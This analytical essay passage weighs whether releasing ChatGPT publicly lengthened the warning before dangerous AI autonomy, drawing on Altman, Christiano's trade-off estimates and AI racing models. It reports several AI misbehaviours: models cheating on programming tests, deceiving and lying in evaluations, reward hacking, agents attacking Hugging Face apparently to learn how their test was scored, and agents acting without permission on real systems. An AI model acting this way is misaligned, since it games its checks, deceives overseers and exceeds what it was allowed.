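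Altman has described something like the hidden chatbots course. In The Atlantic's *Inside the Revolution at OpenAI* (2023), he says that OpenAI could have kept building in private "for five more years" and would have had "something jaw-dropping". The public could not then have prepared for what followed, an outcome he called "deeply unpleasant to imagine". Five years after ChatGPT's launch is November 2027, sixteen months after the attack on Hugging Face. If AI had developed at the same speed in private, most people would have learned about language models from the attack.

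Altman was defending his own decision to release ChatGPT, so he had a reason to make the alternative sound frightening. He also spoke as if OpenAI could have kept the secret by itself. Google had LaMDA, Anthropic had a comparable model in 2022, and developers could already use GPT-3. The secret would have come out once any company released a model with a good interface, so one or two years of secrecy seems more likely than five. OpenAI might also have struggled to pay for five years of research without a product that anyone wanted to buy.

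Language would have helped even if the chatbot had stayed private. A company could have briefed a minister by letting her type questions into it for an hour, and she would have understood more than from a week of watching an agent play Dota 2. Release therefore mainly affects when W begins, while language mainly shortens R. ChatGPT's underlying technology was available in OpenAI's API for ten months before ChatGPT launched, but almost nobody tried it, which suggests that language achieves little without users.

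Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* argues that developers have been able to improve their safety methods from one version to the next because progress has been more incremental than some people feared. A company that kept its chatbots hidden could still have worked that way, because its staff would have seen every version even if the public saw only the last.

Credit for the early warning belongs partly to the kind of technology, and not only to the decision to release it. Nothing about chatbots forced OpenAI to release one, but release was profitable because almost anyone could find a use for a chatbot. Few people would pay for a program that beats them at Go, so OpenAI would have had much less reason to release its best work if that work had been a game-playing agent.

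### A later danger with less warning

Without ChatGPT, investors would probably have spent less on AI, and dangerous autonomy might have arrived later. But the world would not necessarily have had a longer warning. In the second row of the table below, which uses invented dates for illustration, a developer reveals its hidden agents only six months before they become dangerous.

| Course | Public first sees the trend | Dangerous autonomy | Warning time | Margin for a law that takes 37 months |
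|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | November 2022 | July 2026 | 43 months | +6 months |
| Hidden agents (invented dates) | January 2030 | July 2030 | 6 months | −31 months |

The last column assumes that a law takes as long to come into force as California's SB 53 did after ChatGPT's launch. In the invented course, the danger comes four years later than it did in reality, but a law like SB 53 comes 31 months too late. China's rules on generative AI, the fastest binding response to ChatGPT, took about nine months and would still have come three months too late. For lawmakers to have six months to spare, the developer would have to reveal its agents by December 2026.

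The later date would still help some people, such as safety researchers. A researcher who took GPT-2 seriously in February 2019 had 89 months before the attack on Hugging Face, and would have had 137 in the hypothetical history. That researcher could reasonably prefer the hypothetical history, at least if useful safety research were possible without access to the hidden agents, but someone who relies on legislation should prefer what actually happened.

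### Whether the rush for chatbots used up time

ChatGPT probably also shortened the time available. The profile in The Atlantic reports that after ChatGPT's launch, big investors and companies in the United States and China quickly moved tens of billions of dollars into research modelled on OpenAI's approach.

In 2023, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped start the team that became METR, tried to quantify this kind of trade-off. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* considers work on *language model agents*, programs in which a language model carries out a task in many steps. Christiano guessed that if better agents sped up AI progress by one day now, slower progress later would offset about half a day of that gain.

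His reason was that neglected improvements accumulate. At the time, companies were spending billions on larger models and far less on turning them into agents. If that continued, a small investment in agents later could suddenly make AI much more capable. Making the easy improvements early would leave fewer to be made by the time the models were dangerous.

Christiano also guessed that a later day is worth about twice as much as a present one. Researchers can then study systems that closely resemble the dangerous ones, and governments respond largely to what AI can already do. Let *c* be the part of a day that comes back and *v* the value of a later day, measured in present days. Speeding up by one day changes the value of the remaining time by

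c × v − 1

With *c* at 0.5 and *v* at 2, the trade breaks even, although the danger arrives half a day sooner. Christiano was sympathetic to values of *c* from 0 to 0.9. With *v* still at 2, that range runs from a loss of one present day to a gain of 0.8. He also thought that later days might often be worth much more than twice as much as present ones. If they were worth four times as much, and *c* were 0.5, the trade would gain a full present day. He still advised against speeding up agents deliberately, because there were much better ways to improve safety.

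These figures don't easily apply to ChatGPT. The half-day figure is for agents, which few people were working on, whereas the boom after ChatGPT sped up nearly everything. Christiano points out that speeding up every kind of progress by a day brings the danger forward by a day, so the average value of *c* across all kinds must be zero. He thought that *c* was probably above zero for software, and that it was well below zero for better and more plentiful computing hardware. The more of the money ChatGPT brought in went into producing additional chips, the worse the tradeoff was.

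Christiano expected early investment to do less harm than people feared. A company that buys up all the existing chips gets one quick boost, then has to wait for manufacturers to make more, and then to build new factories. He thought humanity would have been safer if it had trained GPT-4 in 2012, for $250 million and on a larger number of worse computers, because further progress would then have been more difficult to make and easier to regulate.

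Progress in the years since has shown no obvious sign of such a slowdown. By METR's estimate, time horizons doubled every 89 days among models released since 2024, compared with every 196 days in its earlier trend. If the spending of 2023 had used up the easy gains, one would expect the doubling to have slowed. But progress might have been even faster without the early spending, and nobody can observe that.

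Christiano's case for openness depended more on what people would learn. His "wild guess" was that sharing information about AI's capabilities did five to ten times as much good as the resulting acceleration did harm. People who worked on language models already had a good sense of what the models could do, so he expected new information to matter most to everyone else, and to influence policy more than the speed of research. This was only partly true of ChatGPT, because the outsiders who learned the most from it included investors, who could fund faster research.

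He was also writing about publishing evaluations, which a company can do without selling the model. OpenAI could in principle have kept its chatbots private and published their test results, which would have set off less of a rush for investment. But many people would not have believed the results, just as some academics had distrusted OpenAI's reasons for withholding GPT-2.

### Whether the agents stayed easy to follow

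Christiano also preferred language model agents because he expected them to pursue a goal in steps that a person could understand and would rate highly, with a language model's guess about human opinion informing each step. He contrasted this with *black-box optimisation*, in which training rewards a result and nobody knows how the system reaches it. In 2023 he thought agents could become as useful as people before serious *reward hacking* appeared, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its trainers wanted.

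Within about two years, that looked too optimistic. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike, by then at Anthropic, reviews his 2022 predictions and notes that RL "became a much bigger deal". The early models trained heavily with RL were worrying. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on programming tests, OpenAI's o1 had high rates of deception in evaluations, and its successor o3 lied a lot. In 2025, Leike was nervous enough to write a memo about it to his colleagues.

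By January 2026 Leike thought the memo had aged badly. Anthropic's main test of behaviour uses one model to try to provoke another into misbehaving and a third to judge what happened. The models Anthropic released in late 2025 did much better on this test than those released in May, and fairly simple changes to training had made a large difference. Leike considered the test very imperfect but the best available. He also warned that developers were still working in "easy mode", because they could read and understand what the models produced.

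Later events made the memo seem more credible. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, apparently to find out how their test was scored, which resembles reward hacking. By November, both employees and OpenAI itself were reporting that models had become harder to monitor. The most alarming accounts come from unnamed sources, but the reader who told Christiano in 2023 to expect more end-to-end RL was closer to right than Christiano was.

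Language models have not become as opaque as agents trained from scratch. METR could investigate the agents' reasoning and reach a view about what they had been trying to do at Hugging Face. It would have had much less evidence if the agents had never learned a human language. But AI development has moved somewhat closer to the older expectation, because RL now makes up more of training, and the advantage of having started with text may continue to shrink.

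### What rivals do when they can see each other

When a company shows the public what its AI can do, it also informs its competitors. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of the danger, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and then causes a disaster with a probability of one minus its safety level.

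Suppose two teams each consider the other's success as bad as a disaster, and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2. The model then gives no chance of disaster if neither team knows either team's capability. The chance is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if both teams know both. Teams that learn they are equally capable have the most to gain from slightly reducing their safety precautions. If the teams are less hostile to each other, it can be safer for both to know both capabilities than for each to know only its own.

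In this model the team with the highest score always wins, which makes small leads extremely valuable. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for luck. (Robert Trager is the researcher who said that iterative deployment works best with frequent, minor changes.) If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, state *i* beats state *j* with probability

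P(i wins) = e^(m × kᵢ) / (e^(m × kᵢ) + e^(m × kⱼ))

where *m* is the *decisiveness* of the race. At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss, and as *m* rises, even a tiny lead becomes almost certain to win.

Suppose two equally capable states begin at full safety. Each values its own success at 1, its rival's success at 0.1 and a disaster at 0, so each has an expected payoff of 0.55. If one state cuts its safety to 0.9 when *m* is 1, its chance of winning rises only from 50% to 52%, and its expected payoff falls to 0.52. If *m* is 6, the same cut raises its chance of winning to 65% and its expected payoff to 0.62, so each state has an incentive to make the cut.

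In the case Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m*, the decisiveness of the race, is above about 6. In less decisive races public knowledge is safer, because a state that sees it is far behind has little reason to take risks, and even close rivals gain too little from cutting corners on safety. States are never worse off if they don't know their own capability, but a company can hardly avoid knowing what it has built.

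Historical examples differ on whether secrecy prevents races. The United States had not been hurrying to launch a satellite, but it put one up in January 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. Soviet secrecy also started a race. Around the same time, Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted of producing missiles "like sausages". The Americans believed they were far behind and built faster, and by 1961 they had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. But South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without prompting its rivals to do the same.

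Public matches would have worked like Sputnik, and South Korea and China did respond to AlphaGo with large national plans. Hidden progress could have turned out like either the missiles or South Africa, depending on what rivals suspected. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that decisiveness is likely to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, as each new language model largely is. If so, openness would have carried less risk of a dangerous race in 2022 than in 2026. In a plain-language summary, they tentatively favour public knowledge in the early, uncertain stages of a technology, but caution against relying too much on any one model, including theirs.

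This model covers only part of what chatbots did. Only competitors receive information in it, and it has no voters, legislators or safety institutes, so its results can't show the main benefit people claim for chatbots. Capability is also fixed from the start, so a rival's success can't attract new investment, as ChatGPT's did. The harm from openness depends on competitors learning something new. Google probably learned little about the technology from ChatGPT, because it already had LaMDA, but it learned a good deal about how many people wanted a chatbot.

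### The withheld models as a trial

The models that companies withheld in 2026 are the closest thing to a test of hidden development. British ministers reacted to Mythos within days of hearing about it, although very few people could use it. This might suggest the public doesn't need to see AI systems as long as governments have someone to test them.

But those ministers had known about chatbots for more than three years, and AISI had results from earlier models for comparison. If agents had improved mainly inside laboratories, there would probably have been no such institute to check a company's claims.

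The year's slower disclosures are a better guide to what would have happened. Outsiders waited at least 84 days to learn of three of the four incidents in which AI agents acted without permission on real systems, even though Congress, the press and several safety institutes were already paying attention to AI. Companies would have had even less reason to disclose incidents quickly if nobody had been asking. The Australian officials who heard in September about an agent on their Medicare portal already knew what an AI agent was, but if agents had improved mainly inside laboratories, someone would have had to explain that to them first.
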